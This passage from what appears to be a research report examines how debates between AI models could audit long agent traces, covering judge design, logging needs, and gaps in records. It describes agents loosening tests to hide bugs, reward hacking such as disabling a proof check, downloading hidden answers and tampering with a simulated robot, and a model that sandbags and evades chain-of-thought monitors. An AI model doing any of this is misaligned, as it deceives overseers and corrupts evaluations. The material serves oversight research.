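Khan and colleagues limited each argument to 150 words, partly because their model judges favoured longer arguments even when these were worse. With the same limit, and assuming that an average event has 200 words, the judge's reading in the example comes to this:

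| Material | Events | Words |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction and the final report (events 1 and 4,096) | 2 | 400 |
| The edit and its neighbours (events 2,729 to 2,731) | 3 | 600 |
| The permission and its neighbours (events 212 to 214) | 3 | 600 |
| Four statements by the debaters | – | 600 |
| Total | 8 | 2,200 |

The whole trace would have about 819,000 words. At 240 words a minute, the judge needs nine minutes instead of 57 hours.

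Real events vary far more in length than this assumes. A single event that prints a large file could be longer than everything in the table, and the judge would then need only the relevant part of it. The count leaves out the proposer's two source edits because the critic didn't dispute them. Only the judge saves time, since both debaters still have to read the whole trace.

### The verdict

The judge should write its explanation before naming the winner, as the model judges in *Counsel* do, so that the reasoning can influence the result. In the example, the judge would find that the agent broke the instruction, cite event 2,730 and the sentence in event 1, and add that the permission at event 213 covered a different file.

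A developer could accept the verdicts a judge is confident in and read more of the trace in the other cases. Human judges in the debates by Khan and colleagues gave their confidence on a scale from 5% to 95%. They were at least 75% confident on about two thirds of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

Model judges in the same study were very overconfident, so their stated confidence is less useful. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge at the time, sometimes reversed its verdict when only the order of the two answers changed, while remaining more than 98% confident. It is safer to run the judge twice, once in each order, and treat a disagreement between the two verdicts as a sign of doubt.

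The judge also needs a way to leave the matter open. Chang and Chang include a verdict called "defer" for cases where the evidence is insufficient, and a judge who gives it should name what is missing. If event 212 weren't in the log, for example, the judge could defer and explain that nothing in the log shows which configuration the developer meant.

Chang and Chang suggest two tests of whether a verdict depends on its evidence. A judge who wasn't present at the debate should reach the same verdict from the record alone, and the verdict should change when someone removes the evidence it rests on. For the shop's agent, removing event 2,730 and every mention of it should clear the agent. Removing event 212 should help the proposer, since the developer's permission then looks general. Removing event 1,604, one of the undisputed source edits, should make no difference. If the judge still found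 against the agent without event 2,730, it would have to be relying on something else, perhaps the critic's tone or a general distrust of coding agents.

They describe this test as part of a proposal and report no results from it. Anyone who tries it will have to avoid leaving visible gaps, because judges can be suspicious of what they can't see. In *trajectory-judge*, the model that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 33% of the clean runs, even though its instructions said that not seeing the steps wasn't evidence of a failure. In a trace debate, the judge doesn't see more than 99% of the events, so the same suspicion could count against the proposer from the start.

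### Who argues which side

Khan and colleagues assigned each debater an answer, whether or not the debater would have chosen it. Models assigned the wrong answer often conceded, which the researchers attribute to the models' training for honesty. Such concessions make a judge look more accurate than it is. Kenton and colleagues also tried open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have chosen and the other opposes it.

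A trace debate resembles open debate, since the agent has already chosen what to do and the proposer has to defend it. The remaining question is whether the critic must always object. Chang and Chang want a critic judged by the faults it finds, because a critic that aims for agreement will accept too many of them. But a critic that has to attack every run will make false accusations about runs that have no faults.

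False accusations matter most when faults are rare. If 20 of 1,000 runs break an instruction, a critic that always objects makes 980 false accusations. If the judge wrongly upholds 5% of them, 49 compliant runs fail, more than twice the number of faulty runs. A critic that may accept a run, as in the debates by Elasky and colleagues, avoids most of these accusations, but a careless one may accept faulty runs too. One could make the critic argue against a random sample of the runs it accepted and have a person check what it finds.

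### How many replies

One critique and one reply would have been too few in the example, because the debate would have ended with the proposer's quotation from event 213 and the judge would have had to notice the problem without help. Khan and colleagues used three rounds for a similar reason, since three was the fewest that let debaters make a case, criticise the other side and defend themselves. *CourtGuard* uses two rounds by default.

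In the debates by Khan and colleagues, both sides wrote each round's arguments at the same time. Kenton and colleagues also tested debaters who took turns. Taking turns suits a trace better, because a debater can't explain the context of a quotation it hasn't seen yet. But the last speaker can introduce a misleading citation that nobody gets to answer, so the last statement should contain no new citations.

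Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns had little effect on the judges' accuracy, and in the earlier debates weaker judges became less accurate after the second round. Instead of fixing the number of rounds, one could follow Chang and Chang and stop when the debaters only repeat themselves. For a trace, this could mean ending the debate after a round in which no debater cites a new event.

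### Whether the judge may search the trace

In the protocol above, the judge sees only what the debaters cite and the events next to it. The *ScopeBench* judge, by contrast, could list an agent's calls, search their contents and open any of them, in up to 30 steps. It cost an average of 23 cents per run in a calibration test. To check the judge, an expert read 100 runs without knowing its verdicts. The expert found no violation that the judge had missed, but found that 14 of the 50 runs it had flagged were clean.

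A judge that can search depends less on the critic. If the critic had overlooked event 2,730, the judge could have searched for commands that mention the tests folder. In a long trace, though, this search might return hundreds of results, because an agent mentions that folder whenever it runs the tests. The search could also miss the edit, because an agent that first moves into the folder can edit `settings.toml` without naming the folder in the same command. The agents in *ScopeBench* could make at most 100 tool calls, so the example's trace is about 20 times longer than the longest run its judge had to search.

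Searching also makes the amount of reading unpredictable. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts judges that follow a planned series of checks or debate rounds with judges that use each finding to decide what to check next. With a plan, we can tell beforehand how much the judge will read. A reasonable compromise might be to let the judge open a few events it chooses after the debate, and to record which ones. If these events often change the verdict, the debaters are missing too much.

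The judge could also question the debaters. Khan and colleagues tried this with human judges, and it made no difference to their accuracy.

### Whether the agent may defend its own run

The agent's own model seems a natural choice for the proposer, especially if it still has the whole run in its context. It may know why the agent changed the time zone, and it won't have to reread 4,096 events. But its explanation can't count as evidence. If it says it changed the setting only to speed up the tests, the judge can check this only if the trace contains an event from that time that supports it. The citation rule should therefore apply to the agent too.

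A fresh copy of the model that reads the trace from the beginning would be easier to hold to this rule, because it has no memories to appeal to. It would also meet Chang and Chang's condition that the debaters work from separate contexts. They also ask for debaters with different assumptions, arguing that agreement between similar models proves little. This matters most when choosing the critic, because a critic built on the agent's own model may share its blind spots.

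The judge shouldn't know which model it is judging. Caldwell and colleagues withheld the agent's identity from their judge so that the judge couldn't use it as a shortcut. A proposer that says "I" when describing the run partly reveals that identity, so it is better for the proposer to say "the agent", even when defending its own work.

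## What must the trace record?

A judge can settle a dispute from the trace only if the trace contains the relevant evidence. Coverage is the part of a run that the trace records. For a debate, the useful measure of coverage is which disputes those records could settle. The web shop's trace had good coverage for the dispute about the test settings because it contained the developer's messages. If the harness had logged only tool calls, the critic could still have cited the edit at event 2,730, but nobody could have checked what the developer had allowed.

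### Matching claims to records

In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) propose that a harness should accept a task as finished only after the run has produced evidence of a kind agreed in advance. For a code patch, that evidence is a fresh run of the developer's tests, and for an email that cites court cases, it is a lookup of each case. They call such evidence "hard" because a program can check it without trusting anything the model wrote. Only 2 of the 12 public agent systems and harnesses they examined documented a requirement like this.

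A debate could use the same approach. Before the run, whoever delegates the task would list the claims that the debaters may dispute, and the harness would save the evidence needed to check each claim.

| Claim | Records needed | What could otherwise go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The tests passed | The test output, the command that produced it, and the version of the tests | The agent changed or skipped a test |
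| The agent was allowed to do this | The instruction, later messages, and the permissions in force at that moment | The permission was for something else or had ended |
| Nothing else changed | The state of files and databases before and after the run | A script changed files that its command doesn't name |
| The score was earned | The grader's own log, its code, and the files it graded | The agent influenced the grader or copied the answers |
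| The agent knew about the change of plan | The exact text the model received before it acted | The harness had dropped the message |
| Another agent asked for it | The messages between agents, with sender and task | The second agent went beyond the request |
| The work was saved | A read of the file or database after the run | The screen showed unsaved text |

A passing test result is weak evidence without the tests themselves. In the invoice example, the line "42 tests pass" would have looked the same after an honest fix. Which tests ran also matters. Ng and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming tasks, in which 7.8% of seemingly correct patches failed once the researchers ran more of the developers' tests.

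A judge can check that nothing else changed by comparing the machine's state before and after the run, but this misses temporary changes. An agent could loosen a test, run the suite and then restore the test, and the two states would match. To rule this out, the harness would have to log every write to the tests folder, including writes by scripts that the agent started.

### What the agent saw and did

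The model's outputs, tool calls and tool results are the easiest to record because they all pass through the harness. The trace must also record the model's inputs, which are easy to overlook. Suppose the developer withdrew a permission at event 1,900 and the agent used it at event 2,500. If the harness had dropped old messages to save space, the withdrawal may no longer have been in the agent's context. The action was still unauthorized, but the developer would want to repair the harness.

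Each input repeats most of the one before it, so saving them all in full would be wasteful. If the shop's agent made 2,048 calls and each included everything so far, the inputs would total roughly 840 million words, while the trace itself would be 819,000 words long. The harness can instead store each event once and record which events each call included.

The trace should also distinguish the agent's words from what the environment returned. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti et al., 2026) does this in a system that explains runs to users. The system splits the task into requirements and checks, for each one, whether the agent's next action treats it as settled and whether anything the agent wrote or the environment returned supports that. A critic could investigate the mismatches, for example when an agent books a hotel as if it had confirmed the dates but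 no event contains a confirmation. The system doesn't judge whether the final answer is correct.

This division can fail, as with the command that only prints "all tests passed", because the environment then returns the agent's own words.

### When the score is in dispute

Records of an agent's actions may not be enough to show whether it earned its score. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking on three benchmarks. They selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones, had three annotators review each, and found reward hacking in 314 (69%). This figure doesn't measure the rate in ordinary runs, because the collection includes exploits that people elicited on purpose.

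The researchers then gave a model only the task description, the trajectory as the agent saw it, and the outcome, and asked whether the agent had hacked the reward. On a sample of 40 (the reported error rates work out only if this means 40 hacked and 40 clean runs), its accuracy was 36.4%. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the clean runs. The paper's evaluations used Claude Opus 5, so an outdated model doesn't explain these results.

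The annotators' settled labels cited four kinds of evidence:

- the transcript, for what the agent attempted
- the grader's source code, for which attempts could affect the result
- the outcome record, for whether an attempt reached the score
- the task's configuration and the build of its environment, for whether the opportunity existed at all

One run shows why the grader's code and inputs matter. The agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. It submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that turned off the central check. The grader rebuilt the project in a separate environment, applied the setting, and gave full marks. Earlier in the run, the agent had tried to tamper with a build cache, but that change never reached the grader. Both changes look suspicious in a transcript, but only the grader's records show which one produced the score.

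In another task, an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in a public repository, converted them to the required format, and passed all ten tests. A different run solved the same task honestly and got the same score. A judge can't tell the two runs apart from the submitted file, so it needs a record of the downloads, and someone has to recognise that the downloaded files were the answers.

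The exploit can even happen after the agent's last action. One agent was asked to write a program to plan the movements of a simulated two-legged robot. When the grader ran the program, the program rewrote the robot's description so that its parts weighed almost nothing, which would make nearly any movement pass. The agent's log contains the edits that created the program, but not the change to the robot.

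BenchShield adds records of what passes between the agent and the grader. They cover the protected files the agent could see, the ones it changed, what it submitted, what the grader ran on, where the score came from, and what the agent could see afterwards. Separate models then interpret the records that require judgment, such as whether a downloaded file contained the answers. In a test on 144 runs, the system gave a verdict on 126 and was right about 121 of them, or 96%. If the 18 undecided runs are counted as errors, its accuracy is 84%. It wrongly accused three honest runs and certified none of the exploits as clean.

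The difference between 36% and 96% doesn't isolate the value of the extra records, because the two tests used different sets of runs, and only the full system could decline to answer and had several models working on each case. Zheng and colleagues take the 36% as confirmation that a trajectory carries too little signal, but a model with no useful information should get about half of a balanced sample right. This model did worse, so something in the transcripts probably misled it, and a better prompt might help a lot.

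Transcripts work better for some other questions, such as whether the agent made a forbidden request. The *ScopeBench* judge looked for these requests, which are visible in the tool calls themselves. Whether a score was unearned depends instead on what the grader did with the agent's work.

The grader's log has to be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could edit it too. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) takes all its evidence from channels that agents can't manipulate and hides the scoring rules until the run is over. This separation can fail. In one of the *BenchShield* runs, an agent found that the service managing its container accepted commands without a password, and used the service to write a file into a locked folder. The grader rejected the file and gave a score of zero. Since the agent gained no points, a critic would lose a debate about whether it earned its score dishonestly,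 but could still win one about whether it broke the rules.

### Looking at the machine itself

A judge can sometimes check claims about the result of a run by inspecting the machine afterward. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that checks the work of agents operating phones, desktops and websites. In one condition, the model can read the machine's files, databases and settings after the run. In the other, it has only a recording, mainly screenshots and a log of actions.

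On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the verifier could settle 45% of the runs from the phone's screen alone. When it could also read files and databases, it settled 82%. With unsettled runs counted as failures, its accuracy rose from 77% to 90.5%, and every additional correct decision relied on that stored data. It wrongly passed three failed runs in both conditions.

The contents of a recording also affect how many runs the verifier can settle. On website tasks, it settled 33% of the runs with screenshots and 75% with accessibility trees, which are text descriptions of the elements on a page. Overall accuracy stayed at 80%, however, because for unsettled runs the verifier fell back on a quick first judgment, which was often right.

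These results don't show how much better a live machine is than a recording of the same run. Accuracy on AndroidWorld was higher for recordings, at 94.3%, but the two settings treat unsettled runs differently and may not cover the same runs.

A snapshot taken before the run is also useful. In one case, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. Two other judges passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store. The harness takes a snapshot of the app storage before each run, so the verifier can tell new files from old ones.

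A debate could adopt Sun and colleagues' distinction between attested and asserted evidence. Attested evidence includes a file read or a screenshot taken after an action, while asserted evidence includes the agent's message that it has finished and a screenshot from just before it pressed "save". Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it can't by itself establish that the agent met a requirement.

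A live machine's final state is lost once somebody changes it, so Sun and colleagues save a snapshot of the phone at the end of the run. Restoring the snapshot takes about 15 seconds. Debaters could cite it, and a judge could open it during the debate. They would still need the log, because the final state of the billing task is the same whether the agent matched the records or downloaded the answers.

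Snapshots can also expose grader errors. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, the official grader failed 28 runs that VeriCUA passed, and Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of these disagreements to mistakes by the grader.

### Who allowed the action

Developers keep logs mainly to find bugs, and these logs often don't show who authorised an action. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed that the system recorded what the agent did, but only 17 clearly described the limits of the agent's authority. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted the message. One person did most of the classification, and the systems may have controls that their public descriptions omit, so the counts don't show how common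 the gap is in practice.

If the log doesn't record whose request each action served, it is hard to work this out afterwards. Suppose Tom asks an agent for a salary report while Priya asks the same agent to summarise some project files. The log shows that the agent opened the salary file, which was fine if it did so for Tom and a violation if it did so for Priya. If each entry contains only the agent, the action, the file and the time, the log is identical in both cases.

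Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove this in general in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. The proof is short because it assumes that the log contains nothing about which task an action belonged to. The paper's worked example doesn't illustrate the point, because its two ways of assigning six events to tasks are the same. In practice, software must label each action with its task when the action happens. A session number isn't enough, because a retry may start a new session for the same task, and a second agent helping with the task will have its own session.

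In a run with several agents, each agent may have a valid credential even though nobody can trace the final action back to a human request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers such an action more dangerous than one without credentials, because it looks legitimate. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs to know to trace the action: who started the work and with what authority, which agent delegated to which, what data each one used, and which agent combined the results. It adds that the reviewer shouldn't have to look up permissions in the live system, where they may have changed since the run.

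### Does the agent's written reasoning belong in the trace?

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging it, including plans the agent rejected. This reasoning can reveal intent that the agent's actions don't. If the shop's agent had written before event 2,730 that switching to UTC would hide the bug, the proposer could hardly argue that the change was meant to speed up the tests.

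But the agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its action. Ng and colleagues count it as soft evidence because relying on it means trusting the agent's own account. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026) recounts that a mid-2025 paper, whose co-authors included several OpenAI researchers, called monitoring this reasoning valuable but "fragile".

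Since then, the chain of thought has become less informative for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested.

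OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. It has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. But the decrease seems to extend to OpenAI's standard evaluations too, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. Several safety experts worry more about later models. They told Fortune, in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), that other companies may extend Astra's design until people can't read a model's reasoning steps at all.

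The reasoning still seems worth recording, but it should count for more as evidence against the agent than as evidence in its favor. An agent has little reason to invent a plan to cheat, so a written plan followed by the matching action is strong evidence for the critic. A plan alone is not strong evidence, because the agent may have considered cheating and decided against it. An innocent explanation is weak evidence for the proposer, and the absence of an incriminating passage is even weaker, particularly with a model like Astra. How much the reasoning should count could change if developers train agents on verdicts that use it, since the agents might learn to leave things out.

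### Privacy, secrets and storage

A trace that could settle every dispute would contain a lot of private material. Shi and DiFranzo warn that rich logs can expose users' content, employees' actions and passwords to developers and auditors who don't need them. They recommend limiting who may see the records and for how long, and creating a separate view for each purpose. For example, an auditor might get one view, and a customer whose booking the agent changed might get a shorter one. Each view should use the same identifier for a given action, so that people can match the action to the underlying record.

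In a debate, the judge sees little of this material, but the debaters see all of it. If another company runs the debater models, that company receives the whole trace.

Passwords and access keys should stay out of the trace. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the log of a request between agents must include the authorisation token used, but anyone who reads a token that is still valid may be able to use it. The guide's sample code instead stores a list of the permissions granted, which is safer. The harness could replace any other secret with a fixed label, such as "key 3", so that a critic can still show that the agent used the same key twice.

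Hiding more than this makes some disputes impossible to settle. Mishra and Sharad's design works without reading prompts or the contents of files and messages. It can show which documents an agent opened for a task and whom the agent shared them with, but not whether a message the agent wrote revealed a customer's address.

Saving the state of a machine takes far more storage than saving text. The shop's trace would take about 5 megabytes as text. A one-megabyte screenshot per event would add 4 gigabytes, and a full copy of a 20-gigabyte disk after each event would take 82 terabytes. Saving only the changes to the disk after each event would take far less. For most tasks, it may be enough to save the full state at the start, at the end, and just before any action that is hard to reverse, such as deleting a database.

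## What can be concluded from an incomplete trace?

Most harnesses miss some events, and a missing event affects the two debaters unequally. The critic needs only one genuine event to prove that the web shop's agent edited a test, but to prove that it didn't, the proposer needs a log that would have recorded any such edit. The critic can therefore still prove the edit when a hundred events from the rest of the run are missing, while a gap of a few seconds may leave the proposer unable to prove that there was none.

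The critic sometimes needs a complete record too, though a much smaller one. The edit at event 2,730 broke the instruction only if the developer hadn't allowed it, so the critic needs all of the developer's messages to show a violation, even though the log of tool calls can have many gaps.

### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this asymmetry in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. In their example, a firm claims that "a person approves every external email" from its agent. They narrow this to a claim an auditor can check, that before the agent sent any external email with an attachment in March, a person had approved a grant for it. A grant is a recorded permission, which here names the recipient and the exact attachment. Three systems keep logs: the agent, the server that issues grants, and the mail gateway that every external email must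 pass through.

The auditor can give one of three verdicts on the claim that every email complied with the policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one email broke the policy. It is supported if every recorded email complied and there is evidence that the records captured every email. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

The proof assumes that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its own log but never invents any. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter their logs. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

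Two different versions of March could produce the same agent log. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends email c without a grant and leaves c out of its log. An auditor who reads only that log must therefore give the same verdict in both versions. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

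If the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing the independent records, no sound rule ever returns "supported", however long and detailed the agent's own log is. Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence. If the records show that the agent sent an email, and the complete grant log contains no grant for it, the claim is false in every history that fits the records. In the paper's example, the agent sent one email to a press address after a confirmation in its chat interface, but the server had issued no grant. That email contradicts the claim for all of March, even though the records for other emails have gaps.

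This breach depends on the absence of a grant, so the auditor has to know that the grant log would have recorded one if it had been given. That knowledge is unnecessary when a rule has no exceptions, because the forbidden action is itself the breach.

The assumption that agents never invent actions is reasonable for actions that would incriminate them, but less safe for actions that would clear them, such as a test run or an approval. If the agent is accused of never running the tests, the proposer can answer by citing one event, but only if that event really happened. For approvals, Zhao and colleagues require a record that the audited party didn't write. The same precaution makes sense for any event that the proposer's case depends on.

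The paper's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, a gateway log can't support the claim if some emails bypass the gateway. The example was made up for teaching, and the researchers haven't tested the method on real agents.

### A sealed log can still be missing events

Signatures and hash chains protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an entry breaks the link to the next. Whoever controls the log could recompute the later hashes, but the final hash would then differ from a copy of it that an outside party had saved.

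A log is complete if it contains every event. An unlogged event leaves no broken link in a hash chain. Zhao and colleagues therefore prove that signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the hashes can't justify a verdict of "supported" either, if the agent could have left a forbidden action out of the log.

The same paper cites an experiment on this from *Hearsay* (2026), in which Dai, Yang and colleagues modified aider, a harness for coding agents, to falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain that aider computed over its own record passed verification in all 28 runs, but a log that the researchers kept outside the harness revealed the falsification in every run.

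The first result follows almost by definition, because the harness falsified the record before hashing it. The second came from an easy test, since the researchers knew what they had falsified.

The outside log also revealed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It also rejected calls with invalid arguments without recording them. In one set of runs, driven by GPT-5.5, 19 of 28 records lacked tool calls for these reasons. The missing calls were attempts that SWE-agent never executed, so they didn't affect the machine. But if the model had tried to delete a protected file in one of them, a critic would have had no record of the attempt to cite. Across 365 unaltered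 records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a trace is incomplete. Dai and colleagues asked two models whether each aider record was a faithful account of its run. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged as doubtful 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 faithful ones. In a separate test, human readers judged each record by a majority of three and missed 30 of 46 omissions.

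The models noticed the added sentences much more often, one in all 14 cases and the other in 11. Each sentence reported a test run, but the record showed no test output. When the researchers asked only what had happened in the agent's run, Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the false sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times. A critic should therefore have explicit instructions to look for claims without supporting output. Instructions are less likely to help with a missing reply, because it may leave nothing to notice.

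### Who should lose when the log has a gap?

When a record has a gap, the judge could count it against the proposer, count it against the critic, or answer "undetermined". The best rule depends on how the gap arose and who keeps the log. Zhao and colleagues ask who should bear the uncertainty, but only as a discussion question, and no experiment seems to have compared these rules in a debate.

#### A log lost by accident

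In another case from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's entry for an email lists no grant, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Perhaps nobody approved the email, or the record of its approval was lost with the log.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs break a rule, and that accidents destroy the decisive record in a tenth of all runs. On average, 98 compliant runs and 2 faulty ones lose that record.

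| If the gap counts | Compliant runs that fail | Faulty runs that pass | Runs left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the proposer | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Against the critic | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| As "undetermined" | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Zhao and colleagues reject the first rule here, because a grant missing from the surviving records may still have existed. The second rule makes few errors, but only because breaches are rare in this example, and one of the two faulty runs might have deleted a database. The third rule makes no errors, but somebody still has to decide what to do with 100 runs. If the company accepts them all, the result is the same as under the second rule.

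The choice of rule also affects how many logs go missing. Suppose the company that sells the agent keeps the log. If gaps count against the critic, the seller's easiest way to defend a faulty run is to lose its log, whereas counting gaps against the proposer gives the seller a reason to invest in reliable storage. But if a customer who wants a refund keeps the log, counting gaps against the proposer lets the customer gain by losing it. A rule that penalises gaps should therefore count them against the side that kept the log.

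A gap is stronger evidence of a fault when accidental gaps are rarer. Suppose the seller deletes the logs of 18 of the 20 faulty runs, while accidents still destroy the logs of a tenth of the compliant ones. Then 116 runs would have gaps, but only 16% of those would be faulty. If better storage cut the accidental losses to 1%, about 28 runs would have gaps, and nearly two thirds of those would be faulty. Counting gaps against the proposer is therefore easier to defend when the log is normally reliable.

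Zhao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reporting a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separate from the verdict on the email. A debate could do the same if the judge answered "undetermined" about the agent and whoever kept the log received a penalty for the gap. That penalty would have to be at least as large as the one for a proven breach, since otherwise they could still benefit from deleting the log of a faulty run.

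#### A redacted passage

Suppose someone has blacked out the developer's message at event 213 because it contains a customer's name. The proposer claims that the message gave permission for the edit to the test settings. Unlike a lost log, the original message still exists, and at least one person can read it.

If redactions count against the proposer, an agent that did have permission can lose because the paragraph granting it was redacted. Whoever keeps the log then has a reason to leave private information in. If redactions count against the critic, the log's keeper can remove incriminating evidence and cite privacy as the reason. In the shop's run, redacting only the agent's question at event 212 would have made the developer's permission look general.

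A verdict of "undetermined" avoids both errors, but it ignores evidence that someone could check. A better first step is for someone both sides accept to read the missing passage and answer one question, such as whether the developer was talking about the test settings. A hash saved when the developer sent the message would let that reader confirm that nobody has altered it. If the party that controls the passage refuses this, it seems fair to count the gap against that party, since it could have settled the matter.

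#### A channel that nobody recorded

Suppose the proposer claims that the agent sent no customer data outside the company. The harness logs every command but not the network traffic of the programs those commands start. This gap is the same in every run, and nothing in the log marks where it is.

Counting the missing record against the proposer fails all 1,000 runs, while counting it against the critic passes them all. The second rule also makes the unlogged network the safest place for a breach and rewards whoever keeps the log for recording as little as possible. A verdict of "undetermined" leaves every run undecided. No rule can separate the good runs from the bad ones here, but a judge who answers "undetermined" and names the missing record tells the company what to log next time.

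Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, prove a related result for rules that a program can check. If a rule depends on information that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it holds. For instance, if a log records each call to a database but not the query, nobody can tell from it whether the agent asked for salaries.

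It is better to find this kind of gap before the run, when the parties settle which claims the debaters may dispute. If there are no plans to log network activity, the parties can either arrange to log it or leave the claim about customer data out of the debate.

#### Keeping "undetermined" honest

A debater who is about to lose has a reason to argue that the log is too incomplete to support any verdict, so the judge should accept that argument only if the debater names the missing record and explains how it could change the verdict. In the shop's run, a lost message from the developer could excuse the edit at event 2,730, but a lost test result from the first hour couldn't.

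### Partial remedies

#### A second log

The most direct remedy is a log that the harness doesn't write. Dai and colleagues built one that records what passes between the harness and the model, which processes start, and which files change on the machine. Software then compares this log with the harness's own record. The harness omitted anything that appears only in the outside log, and added or altered anything that appears only in its own record.

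In the fairest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 runs with GPT-5.5. They then altered copies of 66 records, and the comparison caught 64 of the changes. The check for additions and alterations raised no false alarms on the 84 original records. An earlier test in five file formats caught 109 of 115 changes, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exemptions chosen in advance. Further exemptions reduced this to one, though the researchers wrote some of those exemptions after seeing the records.

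A harness can also put false information in both the model's input and the log. In 14 runs, the researchers set the harness to change any failing test result to a passing one before the model saw it. The log of model traffic recorded the false result as if it were genuine. The process log exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it stores each program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program reported an error. But an exit code doesn't show what a program printed, so a subtler change to the output could go unnoticed.

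Whoever keeps the second log also has to be trusted. For the runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers compared the log's entries with the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched. But the provider has no copy of what happened on the machine. The experiments covered only tasks of up to seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method works on runs that last for hours.

A second log would be new to most developers. Dai and colleagues had a model inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks and used another company's model as a check. They found that none of the frameworks keeps a record an outsider can verify without trusting the framework.

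#### Markers that show where a gap is

If the harness numbers its events and event 215 follows event 213, a reader knows that one is missing. A redacted event can keep its number, with a note of who removed the content and why.

Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a run, such as a retry or an approval. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, a reader can't tell whether the approval was normal or a way around the policy, or even that there was a first attempt. With markers, the log would at least show that the blocked attempt started and ended. They treat marking phases as an open problem and report no test of it.

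Markers come from the same harness as the rest of the log and only help with events that the harness began to record. SWE-agent's records, for example, looked complete even though they omitted refused replies.

#### Using the records that survive

Other records can sometimes fill a gap. If event 2,730 were missing from the shop's log, comparing the files before and after the run would still show that the time zone in the test settings had changed. It wouldn't show that the agent made the change, because the developer might have edited the file during the run.

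Zhao and colleagues describe a similar case in which the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict stays undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

Limits on an agent's permissions can also narrow what a gap might contain. An agent that never had access to the production database can't have deleted it during an unlogged hour. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a system with such strict limits. The paper claims that partial evidence from this system soundly bounds what the system did, but it offers no formal proof. This reasoning also depends on the limits working. In one of the *BenchShield*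 runs, the agent wrote to a locked folder through an unprotected service, so it had more access than its permissions suggested.

#### Signals in the agents' own text

In a run with several agents, the text may survive without a record of which agent wrote which part, for example because somebody pasted it into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for recovering this information, called Implicit Execution Tracing. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing from a list of likely next tokens, which are words or parts of words. The method gives each agent a secret key that slightly shifts these choices in a pattern readers don't notice. An auditor who has all the keys can then calculate which key best fits each stretch of text and where the writing changes from one agent to another.

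With four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and an older DeepSeek model assigned at most 32% correctly from unmarked text. On two sets of 100 maths problems, the shifted word choices did not significantly change the models' accuracy.

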